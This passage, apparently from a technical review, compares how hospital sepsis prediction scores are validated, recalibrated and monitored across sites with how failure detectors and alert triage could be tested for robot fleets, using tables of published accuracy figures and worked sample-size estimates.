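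These groups are much smaller than a robotaxi fleet. The model assumes that the person's answers are always right and that the software knows or can estimate the chance that a search will succeed. It also assumes that the information missing from one task is unrelated to the information missing from another, so each answer helps only one agent. In a power cut, though, one answer can help hundreds of cars. Software for a robot fleet should therefore probably look for requests with a common cause before ranking them, let the operator answer the shared question once, and then rank only the robots that are still stuck.

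## Moving a score to a new site and keeping it accurate

A risk score's weights and threshold come from the patients of particular hospitals in particular years. Patients, laboratories and staff habits differ at other hospitals, and they also change over time at hospitals that already use the score. Wong and colleagues tested Epic's rebuilt sepsis model at four health systems with the same method, so their results give a good picture of how much the site matters. The data covered 227,091 hospital encounters, 7,401 of them with sepsis.

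### Epic's rebuilt model at four health systems

The University of Michigan, Oregon Health & Science University and MetroHealth each contributed one large hospital, and Emory Healthcare in Georgia contributed six. The table compares the locally trained models at the score cutoff that caught 60% of sepsis cases, counting each encounter once.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
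| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| High scores per correct one, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The last row counts every 15-minute score separately. If staff evaluated every high score, they would look at 21 to 35 of them for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours.

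The third row shows the risk of copying another hospital's threshold. After local training, a score of 30 means different things at different systems. At Michigan, Emory's threshold of 37 would catch fewer than 60% of cases, and possibly far fewer. Michigan's threshold of 14 would send Emory's staff many more alerts than they need to catch 60%.

Oregon and Emory have nearly the same PPV because sepsis is almost twice as common in Oregon, which offsets the score's weaker performance there. The part of the ratio of true to false positives that depends on the score is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity), which is 5 in Oregon and 10 at Emory. MetroHealth has the best value of the four, 15, but its low sepsis rate reduces its PPV.

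Epic's original model ran silently at the same sites, so the researchers could compare the two versions on the same patients. At 60% sensitivity, the original had a PPV of 7% to 14%, and its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The rebuilt version did better at every site and threshold, which gives the many organisations still using the original a good reason to upgrade.

The comparison may slightly overstate the new version's advantage. The new version's alerts were live, so they may have influenced which patients counted as sepsis cases, a problem the Houston test also had. The new version had also been trained locally, while the original had fixed weights, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the better design rather than the training. Performance also varied a lot by site. The original had a higher AUROC at its best site (0.84) than the new version had at its worst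 (0.82).

The new version also lost little accuracy when Wong and colleagues used only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. Its AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, whereas the original's had dropped to the level of guessing in a similar test by Kamran and colleagues at Michigan.

### The first hour without a blood count

Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice to ignore scores from the first hour if there was no blood count. They therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and before any blood count, because these patients had no usable score. The excluded patients made up 9.8% of sepsis cases at Emory, 15.4% in Oregon, 20.0% at MetroHealth and 30.1% at Michigan.

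The 60% sensitivity therefore applies only to the remaining cases. If the excluded patients counted as missed, sensitivity would be about 54% at Emory and 42% at Michigan. Not all of that loss would matter, since many patients who meet the criteria within an hour of arriving are probably so ill that staff don't need an alert. But a hospital that plans for 60% would see more cases without a warning than it expected. The size of the gap also depends on how quickly staff draw blood and the laboratory processes it, neither of which depends on the model.

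A robot's failure detector could have a similar blind period just after start-up. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for two-armed robots that plug in cables in a data centre. The detector predicts what will come next from a window of recent camera images, joint readings and commands, and uses the prediction's uncertainty as its score, smoothed over 50 consecutive steps. At nine steps a second, which Ward and colleagues treat as fast enough for real-time use, the smoothing window alone would take more than five seconds to fill. They don't report how often failures happen in the first few seconds, so the effect of this delay is unknown.

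A detector could lose a sensor at any point in a task. If a gripper camera disconnects and the software keeps reusing its last good image, the detector may produce a reassuring score while the robot drops the cable. Triage software should therefore show "no score" separately from "low score", and perhaps move a robot without a score up the list. A team that reports its detector's sensitivity should count failures that occur while the detector lacks sensor data as missed. These are inferences from the blood-count problem, and they take little effort to put into practice.

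### Why accuracy varies between hospitals

Lyons and colleagues studied this question in 2023, using Epic's original model and more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals in one network. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several diseases and more patients with cancer. The researchers suggested that this is because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. For example, a fast pulse and a fever stand out in someone with a broken wrist but not in someone having chemotherapy.

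The results for each hospital appear in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Northwell Health in New York. In order of how common sepsis was, they are:

| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| C | 4.0% | 0.72 |
| I | 4.8% | 0.72 |
| G | 5.2% | 0.66 |
| H | 6.5% | 0.60 |
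| F | 7.2% | 0.69 |
| D | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| E | 8.2% | 0.70 |
| A | 12.0% | 0.54 |
| B | 12.1% | 0.56 |

Across all nine hospitals, the correlation between the sepsis rate and the AUROC is about −0.8, but without hospitals A and B it is only about −0.2. The sepsis rate would therefore be a poor guide to how well the model works at a typical hospital. It is also unlikely to cause the differences in AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on how common cases are. A high sepsis rate is probably just a sign of sicker patients.

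Lyons and colleagues concluded that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. That is reasonable for ranking patients, but those hospitals usually have less sepsis, which lowers the PPV, as it did at MetroHealth.

Wong and colleagues saw a similar pattern with the rebuilt model. It was less accurate at Michigan and Oregon, which are referral centres for complex cases, than at Emory and MetroHealth. They think the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients arrive with than sepsis that develops during their stay. At Emory and MetroHealth, 72% and 60% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% in Oregon. Patients at the two referral centres also stayed longer and had many more scores each, which gave those without sepsis more chances of a false alert. The longer stays and extra scores can't fully explain the lower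 accuracy, because Michigan also had the lowest AUROC when the researchers judged every score separately. The study covered only four health systems, which differed in many ways, so it can't show which difference matters most.

The signs of sepsis differ even between departments of one hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* examined which measurements were statistically associated with sepsis in nine hospital services. In the emergency department, 95% of the measurements were associated with sepsis, compared with only 38% in intensive care. Lactate was the only measurement that distinguished patients with sepsis from those without it in all nine services. Common markers such as the white blood cell count and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) failed to do so in some. Scores with fixed rules became less accurate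 where their inputs were less informative, while machine-learning models were more stable. Some of the gap between 95% and 38% may be due to differences in patient numbers, since associations are harder to detect in smaller groups.

A sepsis model can also keep its accuracy in a new place. *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested Sepsis Watch, a model from Duke Health in North Carolina, on 205,005 encounters at four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, a narrower range than Wong and colleagues found, and higher at nearly every site.

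This is encouraging, but the move was fairly easy. All four sites belonged to the same health system, and all were emergency departments, where sepsis seems to be easiest to predict. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the PPV averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was between 0.18 and 0.25. So even a model with an AUROC above 0.9 at every site would have produced mostly false alerts at many thresholds.

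The performance of robot failure detectors will probably vary between sites in the same way, though nobody seems to have published results from running one detector at many sites. A detector that works well in a tidy laboratory may do worse in a busy warehouse, where normal attempts also involve odd objects, people walking past and second tries. The warehouse would be the equivalent of a hospital full of very sick patients. The detector won't necessarily work best at the site with the most failures.

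### Local testing and local training

Patel and colleagues combined 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction tools. For the original sepsis model, three studies with 11 sets of results gave an average AUROC of 0.65 (95% interval 0.61 to 0.70), and that whole interval is below Epic's own range of 0.76 to 0.83. The Epic Deterioration Index averaged 0.79, close to the 0.80 average from Epic's own sites, so the company's numbers weren't inflated for every tool.

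The average for the sepsis model depends heavily on one hospital network. Nine of the 11 results are the ones in the table above, and the other two come from the University of Michigan. The spread is more useful than the average to a hospital deciding whether to install a model. Patel and colleagues attribute 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. With this many patients, even trivial differences would give a figure close to 100%, but these results range widely, from 0.54 to 0.72. At a hospital with the lowest result, the model would be barely better than guessing.

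In TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, an Epic spokesperson responded that the analysis mostly covered first-generation models, that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients, and that Epic already advises customers to test and customise. The first point is fair, since the rebuilt model's worst result in the four-system test is far above 0.65. But all four systems had trained the model locally, and its results still varied. A hospital that skips local training has much less evidence to go on, mainly the weaker per-prediction results that Tuttle and colleagues found with Epic's general version.

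Local training also takes a lot of data. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters. At the rates in Wong and colleagues' data, collecting that many would take a little over four months at Michigan but about 17 months in Oregon. A small rural hospital might need several years of records, and the oldest would reflect patients and habits that have since changed. If 3.3% of encounters involve sepsis, as in the four-system test, 35,000 encounters would include only about 1,150 sepsis cases.

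Testing a model is easier than training it. Patel and colleagues recommend that a hospital first run the model silently, with the scores hidden from staff, and compare its predictions with patients' outcomes. Once staff can see the alerts, their response can change those outcomes, a problem that no later test can fully avoid. Patel and colleagues also recommend that hospitals budget for monitoring afterwards and choose their own thresholds by net benefit. Hospitals that want to compare results also need to use the same definition of sepsis, since Dutta and colleagues found that both accuracy and lead time depended on it.

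It is unclear how many hospitals test these tools internally. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly install them without doing so, citing a 2025 study of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues.

### Alerts that change the outcomes

Once staff act on a model's alerts, the hospital's records no longer show what would have happened without them. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a score flags 125 and catches 30 of 50 sepsis cases. Suppose staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of those 30 cases.

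| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Staff act on the alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, then develop sepsis | 30 | 15 |
| Flagged, no sepsis | 95 | 110 |
| Not flagged, develop sepsis | 20 | 20 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 43% |
| PPV | 24% | 12% |

The score is as good as before, and 15 people have avoided sepsis. But an analyst who checks the records will find that the PPV has halved, and might advise the hospital to switch the alerts off. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model in this position as the victim of its own success.

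Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used simulations to estimate the size of this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. In one, they took records from a published model, assumed that alerts had led to extra treatment, and changed some bad outcomes to good ones. The more often staff treated flagged patients and the better the treatment worked, the lower the model's AUROC appeared. In another simulation, alerts raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points. The observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value, and the observed PPV by about 65%.

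They also propose a way to correct the figures. In the example, the hospital would add the prevented cases back:

$$\text{PPV} = \text{observed PPV} + \frac{\text{cases prevented}}{\text{alerts}} = \frac{15}{125} + \frac{15}{125} = 24\%.$$

Nobody can count prevented cases directly, so the hospital has to estimate them from the number of extra patients treated and the effect of treatment. If staff treated 60 more patients because of the alerts, and treatment lowered each one's risk by 25 percentage points, the estimate is 15 prevented cases. If the real effect was only 10 points, the number is 6, and the corrected PPV would be 17%. The correction therefore depends on an accurate estimate of the treatment's effect, which is hard to get from ordinary records because doctors give more treatment to sicker patients. The method also assumes one prediction per patient, so a hospital couldn't apply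 it unchanged to a sepsis model that updates every 15 minutes.

In the example, the sepsis rate among patients without an alert needs no correction. Of these 875 patients, 20 develop sepsis in both columns, because the alerts didn't change their treatment. A hospital can track this rate without bias, but it changes little when the score gets worse. If the score missed 25 cases instead of 20, the rate would rise only from 2.3% to about 2.9%.

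Alerts can also distort the records in the opposite direction, by prompting the orders that make a patient count as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They found that sepsis rates were about the same before and after the switch to the new model, which suggests that this distortion didn't have a large effect. But the rates would also have stayed about the same if the alerts created about as many cases as they prevented.

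Retraining on such records can harm patients. A model trained on the second column of the example would learn that patients with those signs usually stay well, and would give them lower scores. Staff would then treat fewer of them early, and more would develop sepsis. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, a paper on the use of Sepsis Watch at Duke, warns that any retraining has to account for such loops and calls the methods for doing so an open research problem.

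Balcarcel and colleagues also describe how a prediction can make itself come true. Their hypothetical example involves ECMO, a treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. A hospital doesn't offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts a 9% chance for patients who develop severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so they don't get ECMO, and they die. When the hospital retrains the model on these deaths, the predicted chance falls to 0%, even if ECMO has improved and could now save some patients like them.

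Both loops could occur in a robot fleet. When an operator takes over after an alert and the task succeeds, the log contains an alert and no failure, just as it would after a false alarm. When operators stop helping with a task because the software rates it as hopeless, the task keeps failing and the rating looks right.

The most direct way to get unbiased figures is to withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes. Ansari and colleagues point out that this is ethically problematic because once staff rely on alerts, patients without them may get worse care. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole wards or hospitals instead, as SCREEN did, though such trials are slow and expensive, and the model may be out of date before the results arrive. They also recommend recording how often clinicians follow the model's advice. If clinicians nearly always follow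 it, an apparent fall in the model's accuracy may mean the alerts are working well.

For a robot that moves empty test tubes, withholding an alert is much easier to justify. A team could hide one alert in 20 on tasks where a failure hardly matters, and count how many of those attempts fail. The result would apply only to those tasks. For the others, the team could replay recorded situations in simulation with and without help, as Jiang and colleagues did to check the effect of their operators' waypoints.

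Hospitals also have to wait for outcomes before they can notice that a score has become less accurate. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. A robot fleet can usually check the real outcome within minutes.

### Robots that change after calibration

Robots wear out, move to new sites, take on new tasks and get software updates. Any of these changes can affect a detector with a conformal threshold, because its guarantee assumes that conditions stay the same. Ward and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't strictly hold once a robot is deployed, because the environment, operators' behaviour, hardware and sensors can change. They expect long deployments to need recalibration.

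The researchers' results are weaker evidence for this than they may seem. A technician more than 7,000 miles away steered the robot through the cable tasks. The researchers tested the detector on only seven successful attempts and nine failures, with thresholds meant to leave 85% of successes unflagged. Averaged over 32 random splits of the data, their main score caught 95% of failures and left 88% of successes unflagged, give or take 17 points between splits. Four of the methods they compared it with left only 65% to 81% of successes unflagged.

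A score made of random numbers did even worse, leaving only 55% of successes unflagged. Wear or a new environment can't explain that, because random numbers don't depend on the robot. The shortfall more likely comes from the small number of attempts, as Ward and colleagues also say, or from how they calculated the thresholds. FIPER's extra false alarms under changed conditions are better evidence of a real shift.

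Harmless changes can also set off false alarms. In a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block, Ward and colleagues changed the block's colour from blue to orange or green and counted the result as an anomaly. The detector gave higher scores. At a new site, boxes of a different colour could raise the score on every attempt, and the researchers list false alarms from background colours among the method's limitations. In the cable task, the score also rose during aborted attempts to grab a cable, which weren't failures but were rare in the training data.

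Software updates may be the most frequent change. HELP's team retrains its robots' control model after each round of human recoveries. A new version could plan more varied movements, which would raise FIPER's uncertainty score even if the robots failed no more often. Recalibrating the detector after every update seems safest, although none of the robot studies described so far measured how much accuracy it loses otherwise.

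Recalibration is quick for a large fleet. The hypothetical fleet of 40 robots could collect the 99 successes needed for a 1% false alarm rate in about 13 minutes, while two robots at a new site would need a little over four hours. Checking that the detector still catches failures takes far longer. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within about 6 percentage points requires roughly 100 failures. If 2% of attempts fail, collecting them takes about 5,000 attempts, which is about 10 hours for the fleet and 208 hours for the two robots. The new site could use failures recorded elsewhere, but only if its own failures look the same.

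Between recalibrations, a team can track the share of successful attempts that the detector flags. If the threshold should flag 5% of successes, 500 successes should produce about 25 false alarms, and 50 would be a clear sign that something has changed. This check doesn't require examples of failed attempts, but it can't show whether the detector has started to miss failures.

Frequent recalibration can also hide gradual wear. Suppose a gripper loosens a little each week, and the team resets the threshold weekly using the latest successful attempts. As the scores of those attempts rise, the threshold rises with them, so the false alarm rate stays at 5% and nothing seems wrong until the gripper starts dropping things. The team could catch this by keeping the threshold from the robot's first week and inspecting the hardware when the current threshold is well above it.

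## Where robots differ from patients, and how robot triage can be tested

Robots differ from patients in ways that could make the hospital results misleading for robot triage. For example, a team that suspects a worn gripper can switch the robot off, take the gripper apart and compare it with a new one. Some differences make triage easier and others make it harder. They also allow tests that no hospital could run.

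### Robots that can stop and wait

A patient with sepsis keeps getting worse while staff are busy elsewhere. Many robots can stop, as HELP's do, and a stopped robot usually stays as it is until somebody comes, so false alerts do less harm. In the hypothetical 40-robot fleet with a 2% failure rate, the detector sends about 24 false alerts an hour. If there are enough operators to keep each stop to three minutes, the fleet loses about 70 of its 2,400 robot-minutes, or 3%. A team could therefore use a lower threshold than the hospital results suggest, as long as the operators can keep up.

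Some robots can also undo a failure. *ARMADA* (Yu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which several robots share a pool of operators. When the system's failure detector, FLOAT, sends an alert, the robot can move back to an earlier point in the task while a person puts the objects back where they were. The software picks the latest point at which the detector's score was no more than 20% of its current value. But if the robot has spilled a cup of marbles, someone has to be there to pick them up. *Human-in-the-Loop Failure Recovery with Adaptive Task Allocation* (2026) also points out that a remote operator can't move a cable off the floor. Triage software therefore has to account for who can fix a problem as well as how urgent it is.

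Stopping can also do harm. Waymo's stopped cars added to the congestion in San Francisco, and a surgical robot that freezes while pulling on tissue keeps pulling. Before a team lets alerts stop its robots, it should work out for each task what happens if the robot stands still for ten seconds or ten minutes. If the result is a spill or a blocked exit, the robot needs a better default, such as putting the object down or moving to the side.

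### Warnings measured in seconds

A sepsis alert that comes two hours early can be useful, but most robot tasks don't last two hours. FLOAT gives no advance warning. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it reacts only after the robot has strayed from the course of its training examples.

*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) tries to get earlier alerts by scoring the movements a robot is about to make. One neural network estimates the risk of failure from the current camera image. Another predicts how the planned movements will change the scene, and the software estimates the risk of the predicted scene in the same way. The monitor sends an alert if either risk is above its threshold. The table shows how far through a failed attempt the first alert came on average, for two robot control models in simulation, with a missed failure counted as 100%.

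| Signal | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|
| Current image | 45% | 47% |
| Predicted scene | 41% | 46% |
| Either | 33% | 40% |

Looking ahead gained about 4 percentage points with OpenVLA, or two to three seconds in a one-minute task, and almost nothing with π0. A monitor that combined both signals helped more and was also slightly more accurate overall.

When a failure takes only seconds, the first response probably has to be automatic. *RoboMonitor* (2026) tested this on a real robot that packs reels. The 40 trials included 18 failures. The monitor detected 15 of them and started a preset recovery each time, and 13 recoveries worked. It never started a recovery by mistake, but 40 trials are too few to rule out a false-start rate of up to 7%.

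In a fleet like this, operators would get only the failures that the robots couldn't resolve on their own. These are probably harder than average, so two minutes per alert may be too low an estimate. Once a robot has stopped or failed to recover, lead time matters less than how long it waits for help.

### Robots that nobody checks

The reel-packing monitor missed three failures, and an operator relying on its alerts wouldn't have known about them. Hospitals have more protection against such misses. Even a patient with a NEWS2 score of 0 has observations taken every 12 hours, and a passing nurse may notice something. ARMADA, by contrast, sends operators only to robots that have sent a help request.

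A time limit will eventually reveal a robot that is stuck, but not one that finishes the wrong job. In *Robot-WATCHDOG*, Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret (2026) give examples such as picking up the wrong item, doing steps in the wrong order or putting an object in the wrong place. They argue that monitors based on the robot's motion can't detect these errors, because the movements look normal.

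Missed failures may therefore matter more in a robot fleet than missed cases do on a ward. Routine rounds would restore some of the protection. Looking at each of 40 robots for five seconds every 15 minutes would take 13 minutes an hour. Checking the result of each task, for example by scanning the label of the tube the robot has just put in the rack, would catch wrong-job errors more reliably than rounds.

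### Robots that fail together

One patient's sepsis is usually unrelated to the next patient's, but forty robots with the same control model may all mishandle the same new bottle. If they share a failure detector, it may miss all of those failures. A detector with 90% sensitivity might miss one failure in ten more or less at random, or it might catch every failure except those with transparent bottles, which made up a tenth of the test failures. The second detector would miss every failure once a site switched to transparent bottles.

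A detector can also share a weakness with the robot it monitors. FLOAT uses image features from the robot's own control model, so it may miss something that the control model also misses. Huang and colleagues also used the same pretrained image network for the robot and the detector.

It is unclear how often this causes missed failures. In one comparison by Yu and colleagues, FLOAT's balanced accuracy was 95% for pouring marbles but only 80% for hanging a mug. They trace some of the robot's mug failures to misjudging how the mug was turned, which would fit a shared weakness. But misjudged images also caused failures in the pouring task, where FLOAT did well. (Yu and colleagues' headline figure is an average of nearly 95% over four tasks. If it came from the same runs, FLOAT would need almost perfect results on the other two.)

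Shared software also has an advantage, because one repair can fix every robot. If three robots fail in the same way within a few minutes, an operator should be able to pause the task they were doing across the whole fleet.

### Outcomes that are easier to check

Yu and colleagues count an attempt as a failure if the robot doesn't finish within a time limit. This is much easier to judge than sepsis, but someone still has to choose the limit, and that choice affects which alerts count as false. For example, FLOAT sent a false alert about a robot that took unusually long to grasp a mug and then succeeded, but the alert would have been correct with a shorter limit.

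It is harder to determine when a failure began. Huang and colleagues averaged three people's estimates for real-robot failures and for failures that happened naturally. Liu and colleagues don't need a start time because they train on the final result alone. For a failed attempt, their target risk rises steadily from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. This shortcut is reasonable, but it fits a robot that drifts off course better than one that suddenly drops a beaker.

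### The hospital precedent for testing

Hospitals have a rough order for testing prediction software. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review about choosing heart-rhythm drugs, lists six stages:

1. Build the model and test it on past data.
2. Test it on data from other places and periods.
3. Run it silently on new patients.
4. Study its early use by clinicians.
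5. Run a randomised trial.
6. Keep monitoring it afterwards.

Two guidelines cover how to report parts of this work. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) covers studies of prediction models. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) presents DECIDE-AI, a checklist for the fourth stage. Researchers following the checklist, which is reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, describe who will use the system, how it fits into existing care and what effect it should have on patients. The checklist also suggests summarising safety outcomes and how people worked with the system. Robot researchers could report all of this with few changes.

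There is less guidance on silent tests. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published between 2015 and 2025, but no formal guidelines for running them. Most reported measures such as AUROC and PPV, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what was happening to patients in the clinic. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* describes a project, CANAIRI, that is writing guidance. A robot team can copy the order of the stages, but it has to work out many of the details itself.

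### Running the software silently

*The silent trial* shows why a team should test its software silently on working robots even if the software did well on past data. The paper describes a model that predicts whether an infant's swollen kidney is obstructed. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, no better than guessing, when the researchers ran it silently on new patients. The new data differed in the patients' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. After the researchers corrected for these differences, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two more silent datasets. A new camera setting or stronger video compression could similarly make a robot's failure detector less accurate.

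Teams can test rankings in the same way. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a tool that ran in "shadow mode", hidden from radiologists and clinicians. Researchers reviewed its output afterwards.

In one day, the hypothetical 40-robot fleet would produce about 200 true and 560 false alerts, enough to estimate the PPV to within about 3 percentage points. But one day may not include a night shift with different lighting, a delivery of new objects or a software update, so a few weeks of data would be better. The team should also record how often scores are missing and how late the others arrive.

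During a silent test, operators must still supervise the robots as usual, and they will sometimes step in before a robot fails. Reviewers should watch the video from before each takeover and judge whether the robot was in trouble. A silent test can't show how operators would respond to the alerts.

### Sampling robots that raised no alert

The silent test tells a team how many alerts are false, but finding missed failures requires somebody to look at robots that raised no alert. The team can choose unflagged rollouts at random and have people watch the videos. If a share $q$ of unflagged rollouts are really failures, the chance that 300 of them contain no failure is $(1-q)^{300}$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $q$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

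$$(1-q)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%.$$

When a large sample contains no failures, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. The table assumes 480 unflagged rollouts an hour and 30 seconds to review each sped-up video.

| Rollouts reviewed, no failure found | Upper limit on $q$ | Missed failures an hour still possible | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 4.8 | 2.5 hours |
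| 1,000 | 0.3% | 1.4 | 8 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.5 | 25 hours |

The hypothetical detector catches 8.6 failures an hour and leaves about 448 rollouts unflagged. If a sample of 300 unflagged rollouts contains no failures, up to 4.5 of the 448 could still be failures, so the detector's sensitivity could be as low as 66%. If the sample contains one failure, the upper limit on $q$ rises to about 1.6%.

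Reviewers could find more failures in the same time by concentrating on rollouts that scored just below the threshold. If they watch 150 from the highest-scoring tenth of unflagged rollouts and 150 from the rest, they will probably find more misses, which help improve the detector. But if the 150 from the rest contain no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate among those lower-scoring rollouts is 2%. This sample is therefore weaker evidence than a random one against a blind spot where the detector gives failures low scores. A team that wants to know the overall miss rate should keep most of its sample random.

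The sample should also cover many robots, tasks and weeks, because 300 rollouts from one afternoon may all involve the same objects. Reviewers need to know what each robot was supposed to do, or they will miss cases where it did the wrong job. They shouldn't see the detector's score. If reviewers notice only 80% of failures and find no failures in 300 rollouts, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1.2% instead of 1%.

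### Replaying logs under several thresholds

A team that has recorded camera images, robot movements and outcomes can rerun the detector on them with any threshold. This shows how many failures each threshold would have caught, how many false alerts it would have raised, and when the alerts would have come. The team can also feed the alert times into a simulated queue, with realistic durations for each kind of help, to estimate how long robots would have waited.

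The team should choose the threshold on one set of logs and test it on another. Yu and colleagues similarly adjusted FLOAT's threshold over 30 attempts, froze it and tested it on 30 more. Liu and colleagues average their results over five settings, meant to allow false alarms on 5% to 25% of successes. Such averages are fine for comparing detectors, but a fleet has to use a single setting and needs the results for that setting.

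A replay can't fully show what would have happened with a different threshold. The log doesn't show whether a robot would have recovered alone if an operator took over at 40 seconds, or whether an alert at 60 seconds would have prevented the failure if the robot failed without help at 90. For hospital data, *AI as an intervention* recommends causal off-policy evaluation, which estimates the results of one way of making decisions from records made under another.

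This works only if the logs include different decisions in similar situations. If operators always help robots with scores above 0.8 and never help the others, the logs contain no evidence about the effect of helping a robot that scores 0.6. To get that evidence, the team could randomly send help to some robots with middling scores on low-risk tasks.

### Injecting faults

Unlike a hospital, which can't give patients sepsis to test an alert, a robot team can cause failures on purpose. Huang and colleagues deliberately caused 230 of their 320 failed attempts, and the other 90 happened naturally. For example, they made a gripper open at the wrong moment, added blood to the camera image, repeated old camera frames and altered the robot's movements.

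| Camera | Natural failures caught | Induced failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| On the robot's wrist | 87.8% | 98.7% |
| Fixed in the workspace | 20.0% | 56.5% |

With the wrist camera, the detector missed 11 of the 90 natural failures (12%) but 3 of the 230 induced ones (about 1%). Part of the gap may come from the kinds of failure in each group, since the detector also did worse on position and alignment errors. Fault injection is therefore a poor way to estimate sensitivity, but it is better for checking that the detector reacts to known dangers, including those too rare to appear in a few weeks of logs. For simple faults such as a frozen camera, Huang and colleagues suggest that a dedicated check may be enough.

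A team can also use fault injection to rehearse a surge of requests. In a simulator, or with robots that handle empty containers, the team could freeze the cameras of 19 robots within a minute and then jam one more robot where it blocks an exit. If two operators took requests in order of arrival and spent two minutes on each, they would reach the blocked exit after 18 minutes. ARMADA also gives an idle operator the earliest request. Good triage software should put the exit first, so that an operator starts on it within about two minutes, and should group the 19 camera faults into one message. The team could then repeat the exercise with a network failure, to check that robots without a connection appear as "no score" rather than "low risk".

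A rehearsal also tests whether people notice the urgent robot once the software has put it at the top of the list. Operators shouldn't know the time or type of fault in advance, because they will probably respond faster if they are expecting one.

### Introducing the tool to operator teams in random order

None of these steps shows whether the software improves results in normal work. To find out, a company could switch it on for one operator team at a time, in random order, as SCREEN did with hospital wards. Randomising whole teams rather than single alerts also keeps the operators who have the software separate from those who don't.

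The comparison should cover every robot a team supervises, including those that never raised an alert. Three outcomes seem most important:

- **Harm:** broken objects, spills, injuries and blocked routes per 1,000 rollouts. Reviewers who don't know whether the tool was on should judge these.
- **Delay:** the time from when a robot needs help until somebody who can fix the problem starts on it. If nobody notices the robot, the clock should run until the task times out or the error comes to light.
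- **Workload:** alerts and minutes of robot control per operator-hour, along with the operators' own ratings of how demanding the shift was.

The team also has to decide what to compare the tool with. Comparing it with no alerts would test the detector and the ranking together. To test the ranking alone, the team can give both groups the same alerts, sorted by arrival time for one group and by urgency for the other. The hospital trials described earlier never separated the score from the response in this way, but for robots the team only has to change the order of the list.

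Such a trial could be fairly short. Suppose one failure in 20 breaks something, so that the hypothetical fleet has about one harmful failure every two hours. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tool that halves this rate, the trial needs about 100 hours of operation in each condition, enough for roughly 50 harmful failures without the tool and 25 with it. Differences between teams and weeks would increase the hours needed, and serious injuries should be far too rare to measure this way.

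None of the robot studies found so far has run such a field test with working operator teams. Jiang and colleagues measured workload, but each participant supervised one robot in a short experiment. ARMADA came somewhat closer by running three robots at once and recording how often and for how long people intervened. Over three rounds, the human intervention rate fell by 23 percentage points, compared with 9 points for an older method that needs constant supervision. Much of this drop came from retraining the robots, so it is weak evidence about the alerts.

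Yu and colleagues also treat a busier operator as a good result, because each intervention provides training data. With three robots instead of one, they collected more than twice as much data in the same time. In a test of triage software, the extra interventions would count as added workload, which the team would have to weigh against any reduction in harm and delay.

Before the trial starts, the company should decide what results would make it switch the tool off. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of how hospitals manage AI after deployment, found little direct evidence about how organisations monitor, adapt or retire their models. For a robot fleet, a simple rule could be to switch the ranking off if delays get longer for two weeks in a row, and go back to order of arrival until someone finds out why.
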